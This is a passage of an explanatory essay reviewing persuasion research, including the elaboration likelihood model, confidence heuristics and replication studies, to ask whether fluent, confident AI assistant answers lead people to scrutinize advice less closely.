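# How signs of authority in AI assistants affect how closely people scrutinize their advice

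## What does it mean to scrutinize advice, and what is a cue of authority?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for advice on health, money, law and work. The answers tend to be fluent and sound confident, and they give reasons and sometimes name sources. Whether these features make people examine the advice less closely is a new form of an older question. Since at least the early 1950s, social psychologists have run experiments on what makes a message persuasive, including its length and the speaker's expertise and likability. Depending on the conditions, people either weigh the reasons in a message or rely mostly on who is speaking and how. The theories and tests from this work also apply to AI advice, with some adjustment.

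Suppose someone asks an assistant whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat. The assistant might say hesitantly that it isn't certain but the rice is probably fine, or say confidently that the rice is safe. In both cases, it gives the reason that reheating kills bacteria. Both answers are wrong because *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium common in rice, can produce a toxin that survives reheating.

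Suppose more people eat the rice after reading the assured version. The tone may have made them think less carefully. Or readers of both versions may have thought equally hard about bacteria and heat, found nothing wrong because they had never heard of the toxin, and then relied on the tone to decide. In the second case, the tone raised acceptance without changing how closely people scrutinized the advice. A reminder to stop and think might help people whom the tone had made careless, but it would do little for people who had already thought and lacked the fact they needed.

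Scrutiny is the effort a person spends testing whether advice is right, by weighing its reasons or checking it against other evidence. An authority cue is a feature of the adviser or the wording that suggests the advice deserves trust but isn't evidence that the advice is right, such as a title, a confident tone or polished prose. Trust is an attitude toward the adviser, while reliance is adopting the advice or acting on it. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

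Trusting an assistant, checking its advice and following that advice are separate things. A person can trust an assistant and still check its answer, or distrust it and follow the answer anyway because a deadline is ten minutes away. Someone who carefully checks good advice and then follows it still relies on it completely. At the other extreme, a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own reasoning, which the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender.

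### Two theories of how people weigh a message

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, started from a literature full of conflicting results. Nearly every variable that researchers had studied, including the speaker's expertise, increased persuasion in some experiments, had no effect in others and reduced it in others.

Their explanation is based on elaboration, which is how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue. For a persuasive message, this means scrutinizing its arguments. The amount of elaboration depends on the person's motivation and ability, and both are necessary. Motivation rises when the issue affects the person, and it is higher in people with a strong need for cognition, a stable tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Ability depends on knowledge, the clarity of the message and freedom from distraction.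 Somebody who badly wants the right answer but does not understand the subject may have to rely on the speaker's credentials.

When motivation and ability are both high, people follow what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and their attitudes depend on how they judge the arguments. When either is low, people follow the peripheral route, and simple cues such as an expert or attractive source mostly determine their attitudes. The two routes are the ends of a continuum that runs from no thought about the arguments to careful thought about every one. As scrutiny falls, cues matter more relative to the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo also predict that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, guide behavior better and hold up better against counterarguments.

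The peripheral route can involve plenty of thought. Petty and Cacioppo describe a student who does not know the material for a multiple-choice exam and reasons that "a" is seldom the correct answer, or that "c" has already come up twice. The student is thinking about exams in general, not about the question on the page. In the same way, a person might think at length about whether AI assistants are usually reliable without considering the advice about the rice.

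The heuristic-systematic model, which the psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed independently at about the same time, has two similar modes. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) describes systematic processing as trying to understand all the available information through close attention and reasoning, and heuristic processing as using learned rules of thumb, such as "experts know best" or "argument length equals argument strength."

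Chaiken's model also explains when people stop thinking. People prefer to put in only enough effort to feel as sure as they want to be, a level of confidence that Chaiken and Ledgerwood call the sufficiency threshold. If a rule of thumb brings them to that threshold, they stop there. Otherwise, they go on to systematic processing if they have the time and knowledge for it. In the rice example, using invented figures, a reader might want to be 80% sure before eating. The hesitant answer leaves the reader only 55% sure, so they think further or look the matter up. The assured answer makes them 80% sure, so they stop. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect that an authority cue could lower scrutiny. The model also implies a limit to this effect, because a reader with more at stake sets a higher threshold and keeps thinking.

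Chaiken and Ledgerwood say that Petty and Cacioppo's model treats its two routes as mutually exclusive, whereas the heuristic-systematic model allows both modes to run at once. But Petty and Cacioppo describe a continuum in which cues become relatively less important as scrutiny rises, so the models seem to differ less than Chaiken and Ledgerwood suggest. The difference seems to be that the heuristic-systematic model spells out how the modes combine. A cue and the arguments can each add to persuasion when they agree, the arguments can override the cue when they conflict with it, and the cue can affect how a person interprets the arguments. Psychologists still dispute how well the findings behind both models replicate.

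### The founding experiments

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) reports an experiment in which 207 undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator. The analysis included 183 of them. The administrator either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or criticized them as irresponsible and immature. He then gave two or six arguments for an unwelcome position, either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to a trimester system. Some students expected to discuss that topic at a later session. The rest expected to discuss a different topic, so they had little reason to form an accurate opinion about the one they read.

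Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no reliable difference. Students with nothing at stake changed their opinions more when the administrator was likable, by 2.59 points against 1.18 on a 15-point scale, and the number of arguments made no reliable difference. However, these are comparisons within each group. The statistical interactions, which directly test whether involvement altered the effect of arguments or of likability, were not significant (p = .24 and .25).

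A smaller experiment with 80 students in Toronto gave firmer support. Chaiken compared one argument from a likable speaker with five from an unlikable one. When a trimester system would affect students only years later, they moved 4.68 points for the likable speaker and 2.18 for the unlikable one. When the change might affect them soon, they moved more for the unlikable speaker (3.73 points) than for the likable one (2.78). The interaction was significant in this experiment.

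Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, pointed out a weakness in this evidence, which is that the number of arguments can work as a cue. A student may agree with a long list of arguments only because it is long. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, later described this rule of thumb as "length implies strength" and cited an experiment in which people who seemed to be processing heuristically agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Chaiken's involved students may therefore have responded to the number of arguments rather than their quality. The same worry applies to any study that compares long and short answers from an assistant.

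Petty and colleagues kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality. Their 145 students at the University of Missouri listened over headphones to a recorded proposal that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. The strong version used statistics and data, such as the claim that these exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as the claim that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post. Half the students read that the proposal came from a class at a local high school, and the other half read that it came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor. The same man read every recording. Half the students also believed that the policy might start the next year, when it would apply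 to them, and the other half believed that it would start in ten years.

The average attitudes, on a standardized scale where higher means more favorable to the exam, were these (the gaps follow by subtraction):

| When the exam would start, and who proposed it | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year, expert commission | 0.64 | −0.38 | 1.02 |
| Next year, high school class | 0.61 | −0.58 | 1.19 |
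| In ten years, expert commission | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| In ten years, high school class | −0.12 | −0.64 | 0.52 |

Students who might have to take the exam responded to the quality of the arguments and hardly at all to their source. Students who would never have to take it were influenced by the source, while argument quality made no reliable difference. Involvement, meaning whether the exam could affect the student, interacted significantly with both argument quality and source.

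The experiment is a standard reference for the claim that expertise works as a shortcut, and it supports that claim for people with little at stake. It does not show that expertise lowers scrutiny. Petty and colleagues found no reliable interaction between expertise and argument quality, whereas having something at stake did change scrutiny. In the lower two rows, the gap between strong and weak arguments is 0.15 with the expert commission and 0.52 with the high school class, as expected if an expert's name leads uninvolved listeners to stop weighing the arguments. But with about 18 students in each cell, a difference of this size could be chance.

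### Three things a cue can do

A cue can increase acceptance by a fixed amount. Chaiken's likable administrator comes close to this case. Students agreed with him more overall, but his likability had little effect on how long they spent reading or how many arguments they could recall. They seem to have read the interview about as closely as they would have anyway, then agreed somewhat more because they liked him.

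A cue can also change how much people think. *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2008) says this happens mainly in the middle of the continuum, where circumstances have not already determined whether people will think hard. It cites 1995 work by Priester and Petty in which people processed a message more carefully when they doubted the source's trustworthiness than when the source was clearly trustworthy.

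A cue can also bias how people think about advice. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1994 experiment by Chaiken and Maheswaran with a fictitious telephone answering machine, the XT-100. Participants read a product description supposedly taken from either the magazine *Consumer Reports* or a promotional pamphlet of the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Participants who thought their opinions mattered little relied on the source and ignored the arguments. Those who thought their opinions mattered a lot weighed the arguments, and when the arguments clearly contradicted the source, only the arguments affected their opinions. But when the arguments were ambiguous, these participants had more favorable thoughts about the machine if the description was attributed to *Consumer Reports* rather than Kmart.

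In the rice example, a reader under a fixed boost weighs the reason as usual, then trusts the answer somewhat more because it sounds assured. A reader whose scrutiny has dropped notices the word "safe" and acts on it with little attention to the reason. A reader with a bias thinks about reheating for a while and concludes that killing the bacteria must be enough. All three eat the rice, so counting how many readers eat it would not show which effect was at work.

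### The argument-quality test

Researchers usually measure scrutiny by how much more people agree with strong arguments than with weak ones. Petty and Briñol explain that strong and weak arguments can affect people differently only if people attend to the content and think about it. A cue that lowers scrutiny should therefore shrink the gap in agreement.

In this example with invented numbers, readers rate their agreement with an assistant's advice from 0 to 100. The advice comes with strong or weak reasons, in plain wording or with an authority cue. The plain-wording row and either row below it form a two-by-two experiment.

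| Wording | Strong reasons | Weak reasons | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70 | 40 | 55 | 30 |
| With cue, if it adds a fixed boost | 80 | 50 | 65 | 30 |
| With cue, if it lowers scrutiny | 70 | 60 | 65 | 10 |

In both cases the cue raises average agreement from 55 to 65, so a study that measured only average agreement could not distinguish them. The study would also need to measure the gap in agreement between advice with strong reasons and advice with weak ones. With a fixed boost, readers still agree 30 points less when the reasons are weak. With lower scrutiny the gap is only 10 points, and the whole rise in average agreement comes from readers agreeing more with the weakly supported advice.

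The test can mislead. A fixed boost can shrink the gap between strong and weak reasons if agreement with the strong ones is already near the top of the scale. Bias can shrink it too, when readers think hard but find excuses for the weak reasons. The gap can also widen without closer scrutiny, depending on when readers learn the source. Petty and Briñol describe experiments on a fictitious pain reliever in which participants learned who had written the message only after reading it. A credible source then made strong messages more persuasive and weak ones less so, because it gave readers more confidence in the thoughts they already had. An experimenter who ignored the order of events would mistake this effect for closer scrutiny, even though participants had already finished reading.

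The definition of a strong message is also a problem. Petty and Cacioppo call a message strong if people who think about it have mostly favorable thoughts, and weak if they have mostly unfavorable ones. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) discusses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's 1990 objection that if careful readers in an experiment failed to prefer the strong message, researchers would conclude that the messages had not really differed in strength, rather than count the result against the theory. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, found that the usual materials also mix up the strength of an argument with its valence, roughly how attractive a consequence it promises. A reader might therefore prefer the "strong" messages because they promise nicer things, without checking whether the claims are true. For advice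 with a factual answer, a cleaner option is to make some of the advice wrong.

### Discrimination between correct and wrong advice

Discrimination is how well a person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice, apart from any general readiness to accept. The usual measure, d′ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how observers tell signals from noise:

d′ = z(acceptance rate for correct advice) − z(acceptance rate for wrong advice)

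The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A person who accepts correct and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whether they accept nearly all advice or almost none.

Suppose people accept 80% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice when the tone is neutral, but 90% and 70% when it is confident. Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong, measured by d′, falls from 1.09 (0.84 − (−0.25)) to 0.76 (1.28 − 0.52). They also become readier to accept advice in general. The average of the two z values, a simple index of this readiness, rises from 0.29 to 0.90. If half of all the advice is correct, they make the right decision 60% of the time in the confident tone, down from 70% in the neutral one.

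If people became readier to accept advice but their discrimination did not change, a rise to 90% in acceptance of correct advice would come with a rise to about 57% in acceptance of wrong advice. They would make more mistakes with wrong advice but would be no worse at telling it from correct advice. The difference in percentages would still shrink from 40 points to 33, so a researcher who relied on it would report a decline in discrimination that had not happened. The z values correct for this compression near the top of the scale, provided that the bell-curve assumptions behind them roughly hold.

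The calculation requires both rates. A study in which all the advice is wrong, as in the rice example, can show that a confident tone raises overreliance, but not whether people became worse at telling right advice from wrong or just more willing to accept advice in general.

Even a real fall in d′ does not prove that people scrutinized advice less, because d′ measures how well they tell correct advice from incorrect advice, not how much effort they put in. If an assistant hedges more often when it is wrong, its hedges help readers spot errors, and a uniformly confident tone removes that clue. Readers would then discriminate worse while thinking as hard as before. Conversely, people who follow only the answers that sound sure, and never look at the reasons, will discriminate quite well as long as the assistant's tone tracks its accuracy.

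### What other measures show and miss

Trust ratings are common and easy to collect, but they measure an attitude, which can itself result from scrutiny. Someone may give a high rating because they looked closely at the advice and liked what they found. In the comprehensive-exam experiment, students rated the author's qualifications on an 11-point scale. Changing the source from a high school class to the Carnegie Commission raised the rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while replacing weak arguments with strong ones raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. Students judged the author's competence more by the arguments they heard than by the credentials.

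Reading time is harder to fake. Chaiken's experimenter secretly timed the students and found that those who expected to discuss the topic read for longer. But students also took longer to read six arguments than two, as would be expected with more text. Petty and Cacioppo add that more effort does not always mean more elaboration. Distracting labels in the middle of a text would make it harder to read and also make its arguments harder to judge. Someone who spends longer on an assistant's answer may be scrutinizing it, confused by it, or distracted by a message on another screen.

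To see what people are thinking about, researchers ask them to list their thoughts. Chaiken gave students three minutes, and two raters then sorted each thought by whether it concerned the message or the speaker and whether it was favorable. Sorting can reveal a bias, which neither the argument-quality gap nor d′ can isolate. It matters more than counting, since the total number of thoughts did not differ between Chaiken's conditions, but the likable administrator drew mostly positive thoughts and the unlikable one mostly negative. The method depends on what people can remember and are willing to write down.

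Asking people how hard they thought is an even weaker measure of scrutiny. *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?* (Lindenberger, 2025) separates objective measures of elaboration, such as listed thoughts, from subjective ones, such as rating scales, which assume that people can observe their own thinking accurately. Memory for the arguments is also an unreliable measure. Petty and colleagues found that recall was almost unrelated to agreement, and that involvement changed what students weighed but not how much they remembered.

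Clicks on sources measure the other half of scrutiny, checking advice against outside evidence. The classic experiments had no equivalent because students had nothing to look up. Software can log clicks without interrupting anyone, but a click does not show that the person read the page or compared it with the answer. Someone who does not click may still have scrutinized the advice, since a food scientist could reject the advice about rice without opening a source.

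Whether people notice errors is the measure of scrutiny that comes closest to what an adviser's client needs. A researcher plants a mistake and records whether people find it. The result depends heavily on knowledge, so a person who has never heard of the toxin can examine the rice answer for ten minutes and score the same as someone who did not examine it at all. People also notice errors and keep quiet, or follow the advice anyway. A study therefore has to ask participants what they noticed, separately from recording what they did, and plant mistakes they can catch.

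## Does a credible human adviser make people think less about the advice?

The 1981 experiment on comprehensive exams could not settle whether an expert's name lowers scrutiny, because the drop among uninvolved students could have been chance. Later experiments tested this more directly by varying both what readers knew about a speaker and the quality of the speaker's arguments. They suggest that a credible speaker makes some people think less, mainly those who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The evidence is stronger for the speaker's honesty than for the speaker's expertise, and some of it relies on effects that were smaller when other laboratories tested them.

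### Honest speakers

An adviser's credibility depends on whether they know the answer and whether they will report it truthfully. In a preliminary study for *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, Priester and Petty (1995) examined which traits people associate with an accurate message, and honesty ranked highest. They reasoned that people who would rather not think hard will skip weighing the arguments if they can assume the speaker is telling the truth, but will have to examine them if they doubt the speaker.

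They tested this in three experiments. In some, they told participants how honest the speaker had been in the past. In others, they relied on people's expectation that speakers argue for whatever benefits them. A politician who tells factory owners that environmental laws should be stricter is risking their votes, so listeners infer that the politician means it. In all three experiments, people low in need for cognition based their attitudes less on the substance of the message when the speaker seemed honest. People high in need for cognition scrutinized the message equally whether or not the speaker seemed honest.

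In the third experiment, people found the speaker who argued against self-interest more trustworthy, and their agreement with strong and weak arguments differed less. This suggests that they scrutinized the arguments less, since a fixed boost from trust would have raised agreement with both kinds equally. A ceiling on agreement with the strong arguments could also narrow the gap, but it would not easily explain why the gap did not narrow among people high in need for cognition. A 2003 paper by the same two psychologists, *The Influence of Spokesperson Trustworthiness on Message Elaboration, Attitude Strength, and Advertising Effectiveness*, reported that people also thought more about a product claim when its endorser seemed untrustworthy.

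Expertise is different from trustworthiness, since an expert may have a reason to mislead. In *How the expertise heuristic accelerates decision-making and credibility judgments in social media*, Meinert and Krämer (2022) argue that signs of expertise help people judge credibility faster by reducing the effort required. But someone who quickly decides that a post is credible may still read its arguments carefully.

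An appealing or confident speaker can even increase scrutiny. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, describe a 1983 experiment by Puckett and colleagues in which a socially attractive source made people agree more with a proposal when its arguments were strong and less when they were weak. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion*, found a similar effect for pitch that falls at the end of a sentence, which can make a speaker sound confident. When circumstances encouraged a moderate amount of thought, falling pitch widened the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak messages and increased the share of thoughts about the message.

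A likely explanation is that people decide separately whether to pay attention to a message and whether to check it. An attractive or confident speaker gives them a reason to pay attention, and an honest one gives them a reason not to check. Somebody who has asked for advice has already decided to pay attention, so the effect on checking probably matters more for them. None of these experiments tested that, because participants had not asked for the messages they read or heard.

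### Speakers who do not fit expectations

How closely people scrutinize advice can also depend on whether the adviser's traits fit together. Ziegler, Diehl and Ruther (2002), in *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion*, varied a speaker's expertise and likability and the quality of the arguments in one experiment, and replaced likability with honesty in a second. They expected readers to think harder when the speaker had a surprising combination of traits, such as being expert but unpleasant. In both experiments, argument quality affected people's attitudes and how favorable their thoughts about the message were only when the traits clashed.

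Doubt about a speaker's honesty may not be enough to make people think. Readers gave little scrutiny to arguments from dishonest speakers who lacked expertise, just as they did with honest experts. In both cases the cues about the speaker agreed, so readers presumably felt sure enough to dismiss or accept the message without reading closely. That fits Chaiken's sufficiency threshold, under which people stop thinking once they are as confident as they want to be. *Source Consistency, Distinctiveness, and Consensus*, a follow-up by Ziegler, Diehl and colleagues, builds on the same idea that conflicting cues should change how confident people are in their judgment, and therefore how much they scrutinize the message.

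Priester and Petty found that people scrutinize speakers less when the speakers argue against self-interest, as a politician might, even though this is surprising and surprise usually makes people think more. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, proposed that trust outweighed surprise. To see the effect of surprise alone, they needed a speaker who was unexpected without seeming especially honest. They chose someone who argues against the interests of his own group, which could look either fair-minded or disloyal.

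In the first experiment, 66 White students at Ohio State University read the opening of an essay about who should receive a scholarship. The writer, a Black student, argued either for an individual (himself or another finalist) or for a group (minority students or the children of alumni). On a scale from −3 to +3, readers rated his trustworthiness at 1.86 when he backed the other finalist and 0.83 when he backed himself. When he argued for a group, their trust did not reliably depend on whether it was his own. Readers were more surprised when he argued against his own interests or his group's.

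To measure scrutiny, the second experiment had another 288 White students read an article proposing free tuition at the University of Iowa for students who joined a service program. The program would be open either to minority students or to children of alumni, and the writer belonged to one of these groups. One strong argument was that the savings could help recruit outstanding professors and Nobel Prize winners. A matching weak argument was that the savings could pay for paint, mowing equipment and shrubbery. The readers attended a different university, so they had little at stake.

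Average attitudes toward the program, on a scale from 1 to 9, were as follows (the gaps follow by subtraction):

| Readers' need for cognition, and whom the writer favored | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, his own group | 5.00 | 5.35 | −0.35 |
| Low, the other group | 6.07 | 4.45 | 1.62 |
| High, his own group | 5.08 | 4.32 | 0.76 |
| High, the other group | 5.80 | 4.84 | 0.96 |

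When the writer favored his own group, readers low in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking) were no more persuaded by strong arguments about Nobel Prize winners than by weak ones about shrubbery. When he favored the other group, they found the strong arguments much more persuasive. Readers high in need for cognition responded to argument quality in both cases.

So people who usually skim can evaluate arguments well when something prompts them to, though what prompts them is less certain. Petty, Fleming and colleagues did not measure surprise among the students whose scrutiny they measured, or compare individual and group interest within the second experiment. They say both steps remain to be done.

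### Confidence and surprise

A confident tone is one of the easiest signs of authority to produce. Karmarkar and Tormala (2010), in *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, considered how surprise changes its effect. People expect experts to sound sure and novices to sound unsure, so someone who does the opposite should attract more interest and therefore have more influence. In three experiments, experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty, while non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty.

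This result, which suggests that an expert who admits doubt loses nothing and may gain, did not hold up in a replication. In *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024) repeated the second experiment, which used a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 participants. Their study was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data.

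The original finding depended on an interaction between expertise and certainty, but in the replication that interaction was close to zero. Its partial eta squared, the share of variation it explains, was 0.00 (interval 0.00 to 0.02). Certainty helped experts by 0.28 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52), the reverse of the original result. For non-experts, the effect was 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.34), which was not statistically significant.

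Confident recommendations were still more persuasive than unsure ones, whoever made them. The overall effect was 0.18 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.36) in the replication and 0.25 (0.12 to 0.37) in the extended analysis. An effect of 0.25 is small and would put the average reader of a confident recommendation at about the 60th percentile of those who read an unsure one. Løhre and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on the reason the reviewer gave for being sure or unsure, or on readers' need for closure (a desire for a firm answer). Neither changed the effect in the way they had predicted.

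The replication tested persuasion, so it doesn't show whether an unsure expert makes readers think harder. Closer scrutiny increases persuasion only if the arguments are good. If a recommendation is weak, an expert's hesitation could lead readers to examine it more carefully and reject it.

### The confidence heuristic

People assume that a more confident adviser is more likely to be right, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, found evidence for it by asking people to compare financial advisers who forecast whether stocks would rise. People tended to prefer an overconfident adviser to one whose stated probabilities matched the results, and took the confidence as a sign of knowledge.

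Suppose two advisers each predict that ten stocks will rise, and both are right about seven. One says 70% each time, and the other says 95%. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the stock rose and 0 if it did not. The 70% adviser scores 0.21 and the 95% adviser about 0.27. The 95% adviser knows no more than the other and gives worse forecasts, but people who rely on the confidence heuristic would still prefer that adviser.

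The heuristic has some basis, because human advisers often have some sense of what they know. A doctor may well be right more often when saying "definitely" than when saying "I think so." But people differ in how they apply it. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, though this difference disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain. Reflective people seem to consider how much confidence the subject allows and to rate an adviser who exceeds it as less expert.

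People also revise their view of a confident adviser who turns out to be wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people judge witnesses, some of whom had made an error in their testimony. An error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. After an error, the less confident witness could even seem more credible. People appear to rely on confidence at first, but once they have evidence of how well an adviser's confidence matches accuracy (calibration), they take that into account.

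That evidence can be hard to get. The people in the witness experiments learned that the testimony contained an error, but someone who follows wrong advice about a pension may not find out for twenty years, and someone who falls ill after eating yesterday's rice may blame a different food.

These experiments show that confidence makes forecasts and testimony more credible and more likely to be accepted. They do not show whether people also weighed the reasons less closely, because confidence could increase acceptance and credibility by a fixed amount without affecting scrutiny.

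### Do readers judge the expert by the arguments?

Research on the two routes usually treats expertise as something readers learn about before they reach the arguments. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin (2004), in *The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion*, point out that readers can also infer expertise from good arguments. In the 1981 exam experiment, the quality of the arguments changed ratings of the author's qualifications much more than the Carnegie Commission's name did, even though students were asked to set aside how they felt about the message. The involved students seemed to ignore expertise, but they might have inferred from the arguments that the author was an expert and then trusted the author for that reason, which would mean they used the expertise heuristic too.

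To test this, Reimer and colleagues gave 97 psychology students in Basel a magazine article arguing for fewer compulsory credits in biological psychology. Its author was either a psychology student finishing a master's degree or a younger chemistry student. Its six arguments were either all strong or all weak. One weak argument was that students would avoid the long walk to the anatomy building.

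On a scale from −4 to +4, students rated the change 1.86 after strong arguments and 0.24 after weak ones. The author's background had no reliable effect on students' attitudes. Strong arguments also made the author seem more expert, which appeared to explain part of their effect on attitudes.

Perceived expertise explained only a small part of the link between students' ratings of argument quality and their attitudes. The standardized coefficient for argument quality fell from 0.60 to 0.54 when the analysis took perceived expertise into account, and the indirect path through expertise was significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test (z = 1.76). The data are also correlational, as Reimer and colleagues acknowledge, so students who already liked the proposal may have rated both its arguments and its author more highly. The researchers expected the indirect path to matter more for students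 who felt they knew little about the subject, but the evidence for that was mixed.

The objection therefore does little to overturn the 1981 result, because students who infer expertise from arguments have still read them and noticed how good they are. The objection does matter for readers who cannot tell a good argument from one that merely looks good. Even after reading every word, they may take technical vocabulary and an orderly list of reasons as proof that the writer knows the subject, and then rely on the writer for the points they cannot judge.

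### One route or two?

Kruglanski and Thompson go further and deny that there are two routes. In their "unimodel," cues and arguments are both evidence, and people reason from both in the same way, by applying a general rule to a particular fact. One listener accepts that a refrigerant should be banned because it destroys the ozone layer and anything that does so should be banned. Another accepts it because Dr. Smith, who supports the ban, is an expert and experts' opinions are valid.

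Kruglanski and Thompson argue that so many experiments found that cues work on people who think little and arguments work on people who think a lot because the experimenters had made the cues easier to process. They examined 13 influential studies. The cue came before the arguments in nine of them and alongside the arguments in the other four. It was usually much shorter than the arguments, though in two studies, including Chaiken's from 1980, the lengths were about equal. For example, a student with no interest in an exam proposal will notice a short line about the Carnegie Commission but may not get through eight arguments.

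If length is what matters, a long and complicated cue should affect people the way an argument does. Kruglanski and Thompson described a speaker through a one-page résumé, which listed work either on university curricula (the expert) or on physical education for elementary school pupils (the non-expert). All the students then read the same letter from him in favor of comprehensive exams. In a reversal of the 1981 pattern, the speaker's expertise made a difference to students whom the exams might affect, but no reliable difference to students with nothing at stake. Among the students who might be affected, the average attitude was 0.22 with the expert and −0.95 with the non-expert, on a scale from −4 to +4.

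In a second experiment, some students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. Students who didn't have to remember a number favored the exams more when the expert proposed them (0.71 against −0.74), but the expert had no reliable advantage among those who did. A third experiment also tested a résumé cut to about 50 words. Distraction reduced the effect of expertise only when the résumé was long.

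These results show that people need motivation and attention to use a long list of credentials. They are weaker evidence against the idea that persuasion has two routes. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, the same fact can work as a simple cue for someone who is barely thinking and as an argument for someone who is thinking hard. The letter also mixed four moderately weak arguments with two strong ones. In Chaiken and Maheswaran's answering-machine experiment, the source influenced involved readers' thoughts when the arguments were ambiguous, as they were here. Every student in the first experiment read the same letter, so the experiment could not show how closely anyone weighed the arguments.

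The dispute may not matter much in practice, because both theories predict that people making little effort will rely on whatever is easiest to take in. Readers can notice a confident tone or a polished paragraph at once, but following the reasons takes effort.

### The replication record

Several of these findings depend on need for cognition, so it matters whether that trait has the effect the theory predicts. The original experiment, *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* (Cacioppo, Petty and Morris, 1983), reported that people who enjoy thinking responded more to the difference between strong and weak arguments. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), which repeated about ten psychology findings across many universities, tried to reproduce this result with 2,365 participants in laboratories. Strong arguments persuaded people more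 than weak ones, but the interaction with need for cognition was not reliably different from zero.

Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication had methodological limitations, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of them. They found the original interaction with a revised procedure but not with the *Many Labs 3* procedure. Members of the replication project then tested this finding by running both procedures at nine sites with 1,219 participants in total (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017, *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*).

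Each side was partly right. The revised procedure produced the interaction, so people high in need for cognition seem to respond more to argument quality. But the effect (f² = 0.025, or about 2.4% of the variation the other factors left unexplained) was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had estimated. The data from the nine sites also didn't confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the one it replaced (p = .135). The researchers still recommended using the revised procedure, with large samples.

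By a standard calculation, a study needs about 315 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction as small as this one. The earlier tuition experiment had 288, and it was looking for a more complicated interaction, in which the change in the effect of argument quality depended on need for cognition. Its result (F = 3.86) is right at the conventional threshold for significance. The evidence was somewhat stronger for the simpler finding, that readers weighed the arguments more when the writer favored the other group (p < .02). Priester and Petty found their pattern in three experiments, which helps their case, but there is still more reason to trust the direction of these effects than their size.

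### An adviser who is always fluent and always sure

Human advisers hesitate over some questions, have visible interests, and are occasionally both brilliant and rude. An adviser who always writes well and sounds sure would produce few of the conflicting signals that made readers in these experiments look more closely. If people also think that adviser is honest, those who dislike effortful thinking and have little at stake should respond less to the difference between good and bad reasons. People who enjoy thinking, or who have a lot to lose, should change much less. People who suspect the adviser's motives may keep checking the advice however well it is written.

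When an adviser's tone never varies, people also lose hesitation as a clue to errors, and the loss can be large. Suppose a doctor answers 100 questions, sounding sure about 80, of which 76 are right, and unsure about 20, of which 10 are right. A patient who follows only the sure answers accepts 88% of the correct advice and 29% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. If the doctor gives the same answers but sounds equally sure about all of them, a patient who goes by tone accepts all 100, including the 14 that are wrong.

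An adviser who always sounds sure should lose more credibility after an error than a hesitant one would, but only if someone notices the error. The prediction that a uniformly sure tone reduces scrutiny would be wrong if people still favored strong reasons over weak ones as much as they do when the advice is plainly worded.

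## Do fluent and friendly answers get less scrutiny?

AI assistants usually write clear, orderly prose that is easy to read, and readers can mistake that ease for a sign that the answer is right. Many assistants are also friendly, which affects how people feel about them and can make them seem less like machines. Some experiments have found that people believe false answers more often when the style is conversational or warm, but there is much less evidence that people examine those answers less closely.

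### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Processing fluency is how easily a person reads and understands a text. People feel this ease without knowing exactly what causes it. A claim may be easy to take in because the reader has met it before, because it fits with other things they know, or only because the sentence is short and the type is clear. The first two causes have some connection with truth, since a claim that contradicts what a reader knows tends to slow them down. It is therefore reasonable to give ease some weight when judging whether a claim is true, but readers who do this will also give weight to short sentences and clear type.

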